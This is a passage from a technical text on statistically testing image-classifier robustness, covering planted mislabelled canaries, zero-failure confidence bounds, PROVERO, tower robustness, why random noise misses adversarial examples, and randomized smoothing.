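In November 2026, Jung and Szyller planted weaknesses in the training data by mislabelling 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They call these images canaries, and gave each one the wrong label that a reference network ranked highest. They compared three training methods, using PGD to try to make each network predict the true labels of the canaries it had learned to mislabel.

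| Training method | Robust accuracy without canaries | Robust accuracy with canaries | Canaries learned | Learned canaries restored at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49.43% | 51.31% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART, a variant | 52.99% | 52.72% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES, another variant | 50.83% | 49.79% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

The usual robust accuracy on test images barely changed, so it did not reveal the planted weaknesses, but the targeted search found most of them. Jung and Szyller also tested two certified defences. Against these, the search restored 27 and 32 percent of the learned canaries, but never within a certified distance. The average certified distance for canaries was less than a fifth of that for ordinary images, which hinted at the weaknesses.

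A miss is harder to interpret here than in the test by Zimmermann and colleagues. Planting a canary guarantees a wrong label, but not that any nearby image gets the right one. Some canaries may lie so deep inside the region of the wrong label that no allowed change can restore the true one. In a separate experiment, increasing the copies of each canary from one to ten raised the share the network learned from 25.0 to 60.2 percent, but lowered the share the search restored from 65.6 to 35.9 percent. The search did not change, so its score partly measures how firmly the network learned the wrong label.

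Much of the weakness may also have existed already. Jung and Szyller matched the canaries with 500 similar images that kept their true labels. The network gave 24 percent of these the reference network's second-choice label anyway, and small changes corrected 99 percent of those errors. Canaries therefore seem more useful for finding fragile parts of the data than for measuring how strong an attack is. They also require a retrained network, which may differ from the one in the car.

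#### Testing verifiers

If attacks find nothing, a tester may turn to complete verification, but verifiers have bugs too. Zhou and colleagues planted errors mainly to find such bugs. Three well-known verifiers (α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou) claimed to prove robustness for some inputs where an error existed. The first two shared a software package that handled some averaging layers incorrectly, and its developers have since fixed it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of this test in which every case contains an error, so any claimed proof probably indicates a bug.

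### How much evidence a failed search gives

A tester who knows how often a search finds real weaknesses can calculate how much a search that finds nothing should change their mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the formula for attempts to make language models produce harmful output. The same reasoning applies to classifiers.

Let q₁ be the chance that one run of the search finds something if the classifier is weak, and q₀ the chance if it is sound. One run finds nothing with probability 1 − q₁ or 1 − q₀. For n independent runs, these probabilities multiply, so the likelihood ratio of a complete failure is

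Λ = (1 − q₁)ⁿ / (1 − q₀)ⁿ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

After a search finds nothing, the odds that the classifier is weak equal the odds before the search multiplied by the ratio Λ. If Λ is 1, the failed search provides no evidence, and if Λ is near zero, it is strong evidence that the classifier is sound.

In one of Kaur's illustrative examples, a strong search has q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1. One failure gives Λ = 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If the tester began with even odds, the probability that the classifier is weak falls from 50 to 10 percent. An undiscriminating search might have q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85. It finds weak classifiers just as often, but one failure gives Λ = 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67, and the probability falls only to 40 percent. Five independent failures of this search give Λ of about 0.13, slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the strong search.

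The value of q₀ depends on what "sound" means. If it means that one particular image has no adversarial example, and the tester confirms every candidate, then q₀ is zero and Λ = 1 − q₁ for a single run. Suppose the image starts with a 50 percent chance of being vulnerable. If an attack that finds 90 percent of real adversarial examples found nothing, that chance would fall to 9 percent. If the faulty attack that found only 4 percent of planted examples found nothing, it would fall only to 49 percent.

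Kaur recommends measuring q₁ with a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. Planted adversarial examples serve this purpose for classifiers, but they make the estimate of q₁ too high if they are easier to find than natural ones.

Trials are also easy to overcount. Under Kaur's rule, an expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has completed one trial. For the same reason, a PGD attack on one image counts as one trial, however many steps it takes.

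#### The 100 empty-road images

Attacks on separately chosen images look more like independent trials. Suppose a weak empty-road class has adversarial examples for 20 percent of its images and a sound one for 1 percent, and the attack finds 90 percent of those that exist. Then q₁ is 0.18 and q₀ is 0.009, and 100 failures give

Λ = (0.82/0.991)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000000006.

That would be overwhelming evidence for a sound class. With an attack that finds only 4 percent, the same 100 failures give about 0.47.

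The first figure is far too low because it assumes the attack's failures are unrelated. Gradient masking could make the attack fail on every empty-road image at once. If the chance of this is 5 percent, the attack has at least a 5 percent chance of finding nothing even in a weak class. It finds nothing in a sound class about 43 percent of the time, so Λ rises to about 0.12. Attacking more images could not bring Λ below 0.05. The tester would learn more by planting examples in the empty-road images or trying a different kind of attack on them.

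## What a random sample with no failures proves

In the hypothetical test, 2,000 random perturbations of each image caused no errors. Because the perturbations were drawn independently, a tester can calculate how high each image's failure rate could still be.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the failure rate of one pedestrian image under uniform noise at an L-infinity epsilon of 4/255. One draw causes no error with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws cause none with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 percent, the chance of no errors in 2,000 draws would be about 2 in a billion. If p were 0.01 percent, the chance would be 82 percent.

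The zero-failure bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have some small chosen probability α:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n).

The tester can then state, with confidence 1 − α, that the failure rate is at most this value. For 95 percent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln α is almost exactly −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule for samples larger than 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

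| Draws without a failure | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 4.50% |
| 299 | 1.00% | 1.53% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 0.23% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.046% |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 0.0046% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00030% | 0.00046% |

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound for a Fraction* (2018), an industrial standard for inspections that find no defects, includes a longer table of the same kind. It explains that confidence describes the procedure, not the particular result, so a 95 percent bound doesn't mean there is a 95 percent probability that this image's failure rate is below 0.15 percent.

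The bound is also an upper limit, so the true failure rate can be far lower. The four-pixel toy image has a failure rate of about 1 in 409,000, but a clean run of 2,000 draws would still give a bound of 0.15 percent, about 600 times the true rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such upper bounds in later calculations out of caution may backfire. For example, someone who chose between two classifiers with clean runs by comparing their bounds would favour the one with more draws, even if it failed more often.

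### What the bound covers

The bound of 0.15 percent applies to one image, one epsilon and one distribution of perturbations. It doesn't carry over even to a smaller epsilon. For an image with 150,528 values, the perturbation set at an epsilon of 2/255 takes up about (1/2)¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ of the volume of the set at 4/255, so draws from the larger set will essentially never land in the smaller one.

The bound can also become irrelevant if the distribution changes. Kaur points out that a sample with no failures from one distribution puts no limit on the failure rate under another, unless the tester can justify a link between the two. All the failures could lie in a region that the test almost never reaches but real inputs reach constantly. A failure-free test on independent pixel noise therefore does not limit the failure rate under glare, which changes many neighbouring pixels together.

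The size of the network doesn't matter, because the formula contains only n and α. *Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) reports that the sample size for its own method doesn't depend on the number or width of the layers either. This is a big advantage over complete verification. The drawback is that an image with a tiny failure rate can still have an adversarial example nearby, as at least 37 of the invented pedestrian images do.

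### Images and perturbations are separate samples

The tester drew 200,000 perturbations from just 100 pedestrian images. Putting n = 200,000 into the formula gives a bound of 0.0015 percent, but this would be valid for the class only if every pedestrian image had the same failure rate. If 1 percent of pedestrian images were vulnerable, a random 100 would include none of them 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and more perturbations of those 100 would never reveal the problem.

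The clean result supports different bounds for a single image, for the share of vulnerable images and for the class average.

#### A single image

For an image chosen before the test, the failure rate is at most 0.15 percent at 95 percent confidence. If the bounds for all 100 pedestrian images must hold together at 95 percent confidence, each needs an α of 0.05/100, which raises the bound to 0.38 percent.

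#### The share of vulnerable images

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, measure the share of inputs whose failure rate exceeds a threshold t. The simple method is to draw N inputs and then m perturbations of each, but they note that this may miss rare failures around an input for any reasonable m.

The clean result does limit this share for some thresholds. Suppose a share s of the class has a failure rate above t. Each such image gets through m draws without an error with probability at most (1 − t)ᵐ. The chance of a clean result on all N images is then at most [1 − s(1 − (1 − t)ᵐ)]ᴺ. Setting this equal to α gives an upper bound on the share:

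s ≤ (1 − α^(1/N)) / (1 − (1 − t)ᵐ).

The numerator is the zero-failure bound for N images, and the denominator corrects for vulnerable images that the draws fail to expose. ASTM uses the same correction for inspectors who miss some defects. With 100 images and 2,000 perturbations of each, the results at 95 percent confidence are:

| Failure rate threshold t | Chance that 2,000 draws miss an image at the threshold | Largest share of images above it |
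|---|---|---|
| 1% | almost 0 | 2.95% |
| 0.1% | 13.5% | 3.4% |
| 0.01% | 81.9% | 16.3% |
| 0.001% | 98.0% | no useful bound |

For the share of images with any adversarial example at all, the threshold is zero, and the random sample gives no bound.

If the tester knows how often an attack misses, the same formula can bound the share of vulnerable images after the attack fails. The attack broke none of the 100 empty-road images. If it finds 90 percent of vulnerable images, at most 2.95/0.9, or 3.3 percent, of empty-road images are vulnerable. If it finds only 4 percent of them, the bound is 74 percent. ASTM allows this correction only when the miss rate is well understood and constant, a condition that gradient masking would violate.

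#### The class average

The average failure rate is the chance that a random perturbation of a random pedestrian image causes an error. In the worst case, a few images fail under every perturbation and the rest never fail. The test then finds no failures whenever the sample contains none of those few images, so the upper bound on the average failure rate is 2.95 percent however many perturbations the tester draws. If all images had the same failure rate, the bound would be 0.0015 percent, about 2,000 times lower. The tester can't tell from a sample with no failures which case is closer to the truth.

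A tester who wants to bound the class average should therefore draw more images rather than more perturbations per image. The bound of 0.0015 percent would be valid if the tester used one perturbation for each of 200,000 independently chosen pedestrian images. Wang and colleagues found that one perturbation per input is often enough to estimate such averages accurately, because a small number of fragile inputs contribute most of the failures. But labelled photographs from separate scenes cost far more than random noise, so the number of images will usually limit the test.

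Kaur describes a compromise that survey statisticians use, called the design effect. If each cluster has m results and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster, the effective sample size is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 2,000 perturbations per image, a correlation of 0.01 would reduce 200,000 draws to the equivalent of about 9,500 independent draws, and 0.1 would reduce them to about 1,000. Kaur warns that this is an approximation and recommends against using the reduced number in an exact formula. When nothing fails, the results are identical and contain no information about ρ, so the tester has to justify a value from other data.

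### Bounds for several classes

If a tester reports a separate 95 percent bound for each of four classes, each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong. With independent samples, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 18.5 percent. The simplest correction is to divide α by the number of bounds. This works even if the samples aren't independent, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances.

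In the invented test, 0 of 100 images in each class failed under random noise. For a single class, the upper bound on the share of images that would fail the same test is 2.95 percent. For the bounds on all four classes to hold together, α must fall from 0.05 to 0.0125 per class, which raises each bound to about 4.3 percent. Bringing each bound back to 2.95 percent would take 147 images per class with no failures. Testing eight values of epsilon in each of the four classes would require 32 bounds, each about 6.3 percent with 100 images.

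The correction loosens the bound only modestly because the bound depends on the logarithm of α. A tester needs it when they look at all four classes and then report the best one, but not when they decide before the test to make a claim only about pedestrians.

### Drawing from a finite set

Some tests draw from a fixed list of cases without repeating any. The list might contain 7,000 recorded pedestrian scenes, or every allowed change to a short signal, as in Dikmen's speech audit. If only one of 7,000 cases causes an error, a random sample of 1,000 has a 6,000/7,000 chance of leaving it out, or about 86 percent.

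*When Zero Defectives Appear in a Sample* (Wright, 1990) shows that when a random sample has no defects, confidence that the whole set has none can't exceed the fraction sampled. A tester who checks 1,000 of 7,000 cases and finds no failures can therefore be at most about 14 percent confident that the full set has none. For 95 percent confidence, the tester would have to check 6,650 cases and find no failures.

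A less ambitious claim is much easier to support. If D of the N cases are bad, the chance that n draws miss them all is

(1 − D/N) × (1 − D/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − D/(N − n + 1)).

ASTM's procedure raises D until this chance is at most 5 percent. For 1,000 failure-free draws from a list of 7,000 cases, it gives an upper bound of 20 bad cases, or about 0.29 percent. This bound applies only to the cases on the list. The ordinary zero-failure bound for 1,000 draws is 0.30 percent, so accounting for the list's finite size makes little difference until the sample covers much of the list. *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (George, 2024) gives simple bounds and sample-size formulas for this kind of sampling.

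### When to stop, and what to report after a failure

A tester can stop a failure-free run early, or extend it, without invalidating the bound. For the reported bound to be too low, the run must stay failure-free until the bound falls below the true failure rate p. The chance of that is at most α.

A tester has to count every draw, including those in runs that produced an error. Suppose the true error rate is 0.15 percent, so that a run of 2,000 draws has a 5 percent chance of containing no errors. A tester who discards each run that contains an error and tries again, up to ten runs in total, has a 40 percent chance of getting an error-free run to report.

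If exactly one of the planned 2,000 draws causes an error, the upper bound is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

The left side is the chance of at most one failure. Solving the equation gives a bound of about 0.24 percent, compared with 0.15 percent for a run with no failures. The tester should report one failure in 2,000 draws and this bound. If the changed image passes the usual checks, the tester should also report that the original is not locally robust at this epsilon. Mu and Lim use the same exact binomial calculation for any number of failures.

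Supporting a bound of 0.15 percent takes 1,996 draws if the plan allows no errors and about 3,160 if it allows one. The tester has to choose the plan before sampling, because switching to the larger one after failing the smaller one gives the classifier a second chance to pass. If developers retrain the network after a failure, results from the old version don't count for the new one.

More flexible methods let testers keep sampling until the result is precise enough. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, explain that ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. They instead use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, so the tester can stop at any point. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, take a similar approach to image changes such as rotation and blur.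 This flexibility makes the intervals wider. At 2,000 draws and 95 percent confidence, their method has a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the fixed-sample version.

*Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification* (2024) increases the sample size until a binomial test shows whether the failure rate is above or below a threshold. If a tester repeats an ordinary 5 percent test after every batch, the chance of a wrong answer can rise well above 5 percent when the true rate is close to the threshold. The tester needs either a confidence sequence or a smaller α for each test.

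### The budget for one failure in a billion

Solving the zero-failure formula for n gives the number of clean draws that a target rate requires:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p) ≈ ln(1/α) / p.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ takes about 3 billion random draws with no failures, as Ray and Thakkar also calculate. At 99 percent confidence, it takes about 4.6 billion.

Hoeffding's inequality, a common tool for this kind of calculation, gives a very different answer. It says that the observed rate in n draws will be too low by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting t to 10⁻⁹ and this probability to 0.01 gives

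n = ln(1/α) / (2t²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) reports about 0.003 seconds per sample for large image classifiers. At that speed, 4.6 billion samples would take about 160 days for one image, and 2.3 × 10¹⁸ would take more than 200 million years.

The numbers differ because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any true failure rate. The results of random draws vary most when the rate is near 50 percent, and measuring such a rate to within one part in a billion takes an enormous sample. When the rate is near zero, the results hardly vary. The exact formula uses both this low variation and the fact that no draw failed. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1/(2p) times as many draws, which is 500 million times as many at this target.

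The gap is much smaller for less extreme targets. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) estimates probabilities to within 0.075 at 92.5 percent confidence. For this target, a bound that holds for any true probability needs 292 samples, while one that holds only when the true probability is at most 0.1 needs at most 171.

Even 4.6 billion draws support the claim for only one image. To support the same claim about the average failure rate of the pedestrian class, the tester would need 4.6 billion independently chosen pedestrian images, which no one could realistically collect and label.

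A partial proof can reduce the number of draws needed for one image. Ray and Thakkar combine sampling with proofs that parts of a program's input space contain no failures. If a proof covered 99.9 percent of the probability, the tester could draw only from the remaining 0.1 percent, and about 4.6 million draws without a failure would be enough. Estimators that steer sampling toward failures can also need far fewer draws.

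### PROVERO's test of a threshold

A tester often needs to know only whether the failure rate is below some limit. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that answering this exactly is PP-complete, and so at least as hard as any problem in NP. They therefore use a random sample of fixed size.

Their printed formula for the passing score is seriously wrong because it uses the variance of a single result, p(1 − p), instead of the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)). With a failure-rate limit of 0.1 percent, 10,000 draws and a permitted error of 5 percent, a network could pass with up to nine failures. A network whose true failure rate is exactly 0.1 percent would then pass about 46 percent of the time. The corrected formula allows at most four failures.

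PROVERO, a tool by Baluta and colleagues, tests in stages whether the failure rate is below a threshold. The user chooses the threshold θ, a tolerance η and an error probability δ. PROVERO aims to return "Yes" if the failure rate is at most θ and "No" if it is above θ + η, and each answer is right with probability at least 1 − δ. There is no guarantee for rates in between, so a "Yes" rules out only rates above θ + η.

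The method saves samples by starting with easy questions. Telling a rate of 30 percent from one of 10 percent takes far fewer draws than telling 10.1 percent from 10. PROVERO proceeds as follows:

1. It tests an interval below θ, initially from 0 to θ. If the rate is clearly at the low end, it returns "Yes".
2. It tests an interval above θ + η, initially from there to 1. If the rate is clearly at the high end, it returns "No".
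3. If neither test settles the matter, it halves both intervals, moving them closer to the threshold, and tries again with new samples.
4. Once the intervals are no wider than η, it runs a final test that separates θ from θ + η.

Each test could give a wrong answer, so PROVERO divides δ by the largest number of tests it might run. In one worked example, θ is 0.1, η is 0.001, δ is 0.01 and the true rate is 0.3. PROVERO needs 4,246 samples to return "No", while estimating the rate directly to the same precision would take more than 55 million.

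Baluta and colleagues tested 33 MNIST networks and five large ImageNet networks, using up to 100 images for each. PROVERO returned no answer in fewer than 5 percent of the MNIST cases and fewer than 2 percent of the ImageNet cases. ERAN, a tool that tries to prove local robustness, timed out on all the ImageNet networks and was inconclusive for more than half of the MNIST inputs at L-infinity epsilons above 0.05. The two tools check different properties, however, since PROVERO can return "Yes" for an image that has an adversarial example.

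| Networks | θ | η | Reduction in samples compared with direct estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.01 | 0.01 | 27 times |
| MNIST | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 687 times |
| ImageNet | 0.001 | 0.001 | 74 times |

These savings look smaller next to the zero-failure bound. In all three settings, θ is no larger than η, so PROVERO skips the easy tests below the threshold. An image that never fails goes through every test above the threshold and then the final one. For the second MNIST setting, PROVERO's formulas give a total of about 83,000 samples, matching the reported median of 83,121. A "Yes" then rules out failure rates above 0.11 percent at 99 percent confidence, but 4,185 random samples with no failures are enough to rule out the same rates at the same confidence.

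PROVERO is more useful when some draws fail. In the same setting, its final test can return "Yes" with as many as ten failures in about 29,600 draws, whereas a plan that allows no failures would reject the image at the first failure.

### Tower robustness

Mu and Lim's 2025 measure, tower robustness, describes a whole population of inputs. It is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label to a random perturbation of a random input:

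TR = P(C(x′) = y), with x drawn from the population and x′ from the norm ball around x.

Tower robustness is named after the tower law in probability, under which an overall average equals the average of the group averages. Here the groups are the norm balls around individual inputs, so tower robustness is 1 minus the average failure rate. If the classifier gets every original image right, tower robustness for the pedestrian class is 1 minus the class average discussed above.

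Mu and Lim bound it in two steps. They first run an exact binomial test on each input to see whether its failure rate is at most a tolerance κ, with an error probability of α. They then use the share A of inputs that pass to calculate

(1 − κ)(A − α)/(1 + α) < TR < 1 − κ + κA/(1 − α).

The lower bound allows for wrong test results and assumes the worst about every input that does not pass. The derivation contains a sign error, and the denominator should be 1 − α. The printed bound is still valid, but it is lower than necessary.

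They applied the method to networks from six training methods, using the 10,000 test images of MNIST at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.1 and those of CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, CVaR, which trains on the worst part of the distribution of random perturbations, had the highest lower bound, above 90.6 percent. Adversarial training with PGD came second, at slightly above 80 percent. With κ and α both at their default of 0.1, the printed lower bound can't exceed 73.6 percent even if every image passes, so these results must come from smaller values.

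The ranking is plausible because CVaR trains a network for random perturbations, while PGD trains it for the worst ones. The ranking doesn't show that CVaR would do better against an attack.

The formula also treats A as if it were the true share of the population. The sampling error is small with 10,000 images, but it matters for a single class. If all 100 invented pedestrian images passed, the true share could still be as low as 97.05 percent at 95 percent confidence. With κ and α both at 0.01, the lower bound on tower robustness would then be 94.1 percent, or 96.0 percent with the corrected denominator. Reaching that bound would take at least 459 error-free draws per image, or 45,900 in total. A tester who drew one perturbation of each image and saw no errors could claim 97.05 percent from 100 draws.

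The individual tests are still worthwhile if the tester wants to know how failures are distributed. A class in which 5 percent of images always fail has the same tower robustness as one in which every image fails 5 percent of the time. In the first class, the car would miss some pedestrians in frame after frame. In the second, it would usually detect a missed pedestrian in a new frame, because the noise would be different.

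## How a sampled failure rate relates to the nearest adversarial example

At an epsilon of 4/255, the attack caused the classifier to misclassify 37 of the invented pedestrian images, but 74,000 random perturbations of those images caused no errors. Both results are normal for images with many pixels, because an attack coordinates its changes across pixels, unlike random noise.

Suppose that the pedestrian lead near one of these images is roughly linear, so that changing pixel value i by δᵢ changes the lead by wᵢδᵢ. An attack chooses the sign of each δᵢ to lower the lead. If all d weights have the same size w and each value can change by at most ε, the attack can lower the lead by dwε. Random noise raises the lead at about half of the values and lowers it at the others, so most of the effects cancel. For uniform noise of up to ε, the change in the lead has a standard deviation of wε√(d/3).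 The attack's effect is √(3d) times that, or about 672 times for an image with 150,528 values.

2,000 draws have an even chance of causing at least one error if the failure rate is about 0.035 percent. This is the rate when the label changes once noise cuts the lead by about 3.4 standard deviations. If every pixel value had equal weight, the image's critical epsilon would then have to be about a fiftieth of one grey level. Real networks give some pixels much more weight than others, which narrows the gap between random and adversarial perturbations. But even if only 1,000 values mattered, an image with a critical epsilon of 1/255 would fail only when the noise cut the lead by about 14 standard deviations.

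### The share of a ball beyond a flat boundary

The same effect has a simple geometric form in L2. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and lies at distance h from the image, and the tester draws perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius r in d dimensions. The draws that fail are those in the cap of the ball beyond the boundary.

By Pythagoras, the boundary cuts the ball in a disc of radius √(r² − h²). The whole cap fits inside a smaller ball with that radius, centred on the disc. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so

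failing share ≤ (1 − (h/r)²)^(d/2).

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove a version with half this value in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. The factor of one half arises because the cap fits inside half of the smaller ball.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If the nearest error is a fifth of the way to the edge of the ball, h/r is 0.2 and the bound is 0.96¹⁵³⁶, or about 10⁻²⁷. The exact share is about 2 × 10⁻²⁹. At a million draws per second, a tester would expect to wait trillions of years for one error.

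If the boundary is flat, 2,000 draws have an even chance of finding an error only when the ball's radius is about 16 times the distance to the boundary for a CIFAR-10 image, or about 114 times for an image with 150,528 values. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a related result for noise in a single random direction. If the boundary is flat enough, the noise needed to change the label is typically around √d times the adversarial distance, where d is the number of values in the image. That is about 55 times for CIFAR-10 and 388 times for the larger image.

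A change to an input can also be mostly random but partly adversarial. If the input has d dimensions and an attacker can search only within a random subspace of m dimensions, the attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times the distance to the nearest adversarial example. When m is 1 percent of d, the change is only about ten times that distance. On four networks, the average measured size was within 10 percent of this prediction. Passing a test with purely random noise is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can withstand a disturbance that someone controls even slightly.

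### Random noise on real networks

Sutton and colleagues trained a small network for each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Their attack perturbed each correctly classified image in a straight line along the gradient. They tried 256 evenly spaced L2 sizes up to 5 and recorded the smallest that changed the predicted label. For every image whose label the attack changed, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations drawn from balls with radii of 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the recorded size.

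They summarise the results with medians over nine of the pairs. The attack broke about 90 percent of the test images that the networks had classified correctly. Far fewer of those images failed under random noise:

| Radius of the ball, relative to the attack | Broken images that failed at least one of 2,000 draws | Most that a flat boundary allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.17% | practically 0 |
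| 5 times | 2.57% | practically 0 |
| 10 times | 40.57% | about 0.02% |

The middle column gives the share of images with at least one failing draw, not the failure rate across draws. At ten times the attack size, for example, one cat image failed 83 of its 2,000 draws.

The share of broken images that failed also varied widely between pairs of classes. At ten times the attack size, it was 4.7 percent for deer and horse and 58.8 percent for dog and truck. The same random test can therefore expose much of the weakness in one pair and almost none in another.

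On ImageNet, with 150,528 values per image, random noise was even less effective. The attack broke 94.2 percent of the images that a standard ResNet50 had classified correctly, and 97.1 percent for VGG19. Random noise at ten times the attack size caused errors on 2.5 and 1.4 percent of those broken images, respectively, and smaller noise caused almost none.

### Why more images failed than a flat boundary predicts

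The flat-boundary formula needs the true distance to the nearest error, but an attack gives only an upper bound on it. This attack searched in a single direction, so it probably overestimated many distances. A modest overestimate has a large effect. If the true distance were about 60 percent of the attack's size, an image would have an even chance of failing at ten times the attack's size. To explain a failure at five times the attack's size, the true distance would have to be roughly 30 percent of that size, and to explain one at twice the attack's size, about 12 percent.

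The attack sometimes missed closer errors. Up to 0.26 percent of the broken test images in a pair failed under noise no larger than the attack's perturbation, which would be impossible if the attack had always found the nearest error.

Another explanation is that the boundary bends. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* shows slices through a network's decision regions around one image. The boundary is strongly curved in some slices, flat in others and far away in a slice along two random directions. The √d result for a single random direction assumes that the boundary bends very little. For a CIFAR-10 image, Fawzi and colleagues' condition requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be at least 15,000 times the image's distance from it. They drew slices that looked nearly flat, but they did not measure the curvature in all directions.

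The noise was also very large. For aeroplanes and automobiles, the average successful attack on a test image had an L2 size of 1.25. Noise ten times that size changes a typical pixel value by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers did not clip the results to the legal range, so the networks received inputs unlike any real image. A flat approximation that is accurate near the original image may be inaccurate that far away.

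These explanations can all be true at once, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which ones apply. A tester can still act on the first. If the boundary were flat, the cat image's 83 failures would imply that the nearest error is at about a third of the distance the attack found. A failure rate this far above the prediction is a good reason to run a stronger attack on the image.

#### What the theorems assume

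The simplest theorem from Sutton and colleagues covers one image near a flat boundary. A more general version allows a boundary that bends, provided its slope stays within a limit, and the bound weakens as that limit rises.

The images also have to keep some distance from the boundary as the number of dimensions grows. The researchers show why with two classes that fill the two halves of a ball, with no gap between them. In d dimensions, a typical point lies only about 1/√d from the boundary, and random noise moves it towards or away from the boundary by a similar amount. If the noise comes from a ball of the same size, about a quarter of the draws change the label, however large d is. Sampling can find errors easily here because nearly every point is very close to the boundary. A classifier that keeps a small margin around its images as d grows is harder to fool, but its remaining adversarial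 examples are also much harder to find by sampling.

### How epsilon changes what a sample tests

A proof of local robustness at 8/255 also holds at 4/255, but a failure-free sample does not carry over in this way, because practically none of its draws land in the smaller set. Doubling epsilon doubles the range of each of the d pixel values, so it multiplies the volume of the perturbation set by 2ᵈ (ignoring the limits on legal pixel values), and the same factor applies to an L2 ball. A uniform draw at 8/255 therefore has a 1 in 2ᵈ chance of falling within 4/255, or about 10⁻⁹²⁵ for a CIFAR-10 image.

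Nearly all the draws lie close to the edge of the ball. In an L2 ball with 3,072 dimensions, 99 percent of them are in the outermost 0.15 percent of the radius. L-infinity draws are also close to the edge, even though about half of the pixels change by less than half of epsilon. The L-infinity size of a perturbation is its largest pixel change, and among thousands of pixels at least one almost always changes by nearly epsilon.

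The volume factor also gives the only general relation between the two failure rates. Every error within ε is also an error within 2ε, so the smaller set can't contain a larger volume of errors than the bigger one. Dividing by the two volumes gives

φ(ε) ≤ 2ᵈ φ(2ε),

where φ(ε) is the failure rate under uniform noise at epsilon. Suppose 2,000 failure-free draws limit the rate at 8/255 to 0.15 percent. The formula then gives a useful limit at 4/255 only for inputs with nine values or fewer. With ten, it already allows a rate above 100 percent.

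Whether a failure-free sample at 8/255 suggests an even lower failure rate at 4/255 depends on the shape of the boundary, which sampling did not measure. It would if the boundary were flat, because the failure rate would then rise with epsilon. But if all the errors around an image lay within 4/255, doubling epsilon to 8/255 would divide the failure rate by 2ᵈ, even though every adversarial example would still be there.

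A tester who wants failure rates across a class profile should therefore draw perturbations at each epsilon separately. The tester can reuse the same random directions and rescale them, as Sutton and colleagues did. The bounds are then no longer independent, but dividing the permitted error probability among them is still valid. The tester can also choose the size of each perturbation at random before its direction. This covers small changes better, but the resulting failure rate is for a different distribution.

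### Randomized smoothing: when sampling does certify a distance

A tester who is willing to change the classifier can use random draws to prove a minimum distance to the nearest error. Randomized smoothing replaces a network f with a classifier g, which returns the class that f predicts most often across copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if f gives label A to noisy copies of x with probability p above one half, then g gives label A to every image within an L2 distance of

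R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The proof works as follows:

1. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Of all networks that give label A with probability p at x, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. For that network, the probability of label A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
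4. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so label A still wins the vote.

The formula for the ball assumed a flat boundary, but here a flat boundary is the worst case, so the guarantee holds for any network f. If f is linear with two classes, g makes the same decisions as f, and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

The tester has to estimate p from a sample. If all n noisy copies get the same label, p is at least α^(1/n) with confidence 1 − α, which is the zero-failure bound in another form. With 99.9 percent confidence, the largest radius that a sample can certify is:

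| Draws, all with the same label | Lower bound on p | Certified L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.5σ |
| 2,000 | 99.66% | 2.7σ |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.8σ |
| 10,000,000 | 99.99993% | 4.8σ |

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 draws, which limited the radius they could certify to 3.8σ, even for a network that gave every image the same label. Near this limit, each hundredfold increase in draws adds only about one σ. They estimate that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 10⁵ draws, but their formula gives about 218,000.

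#### The price of a larger radius

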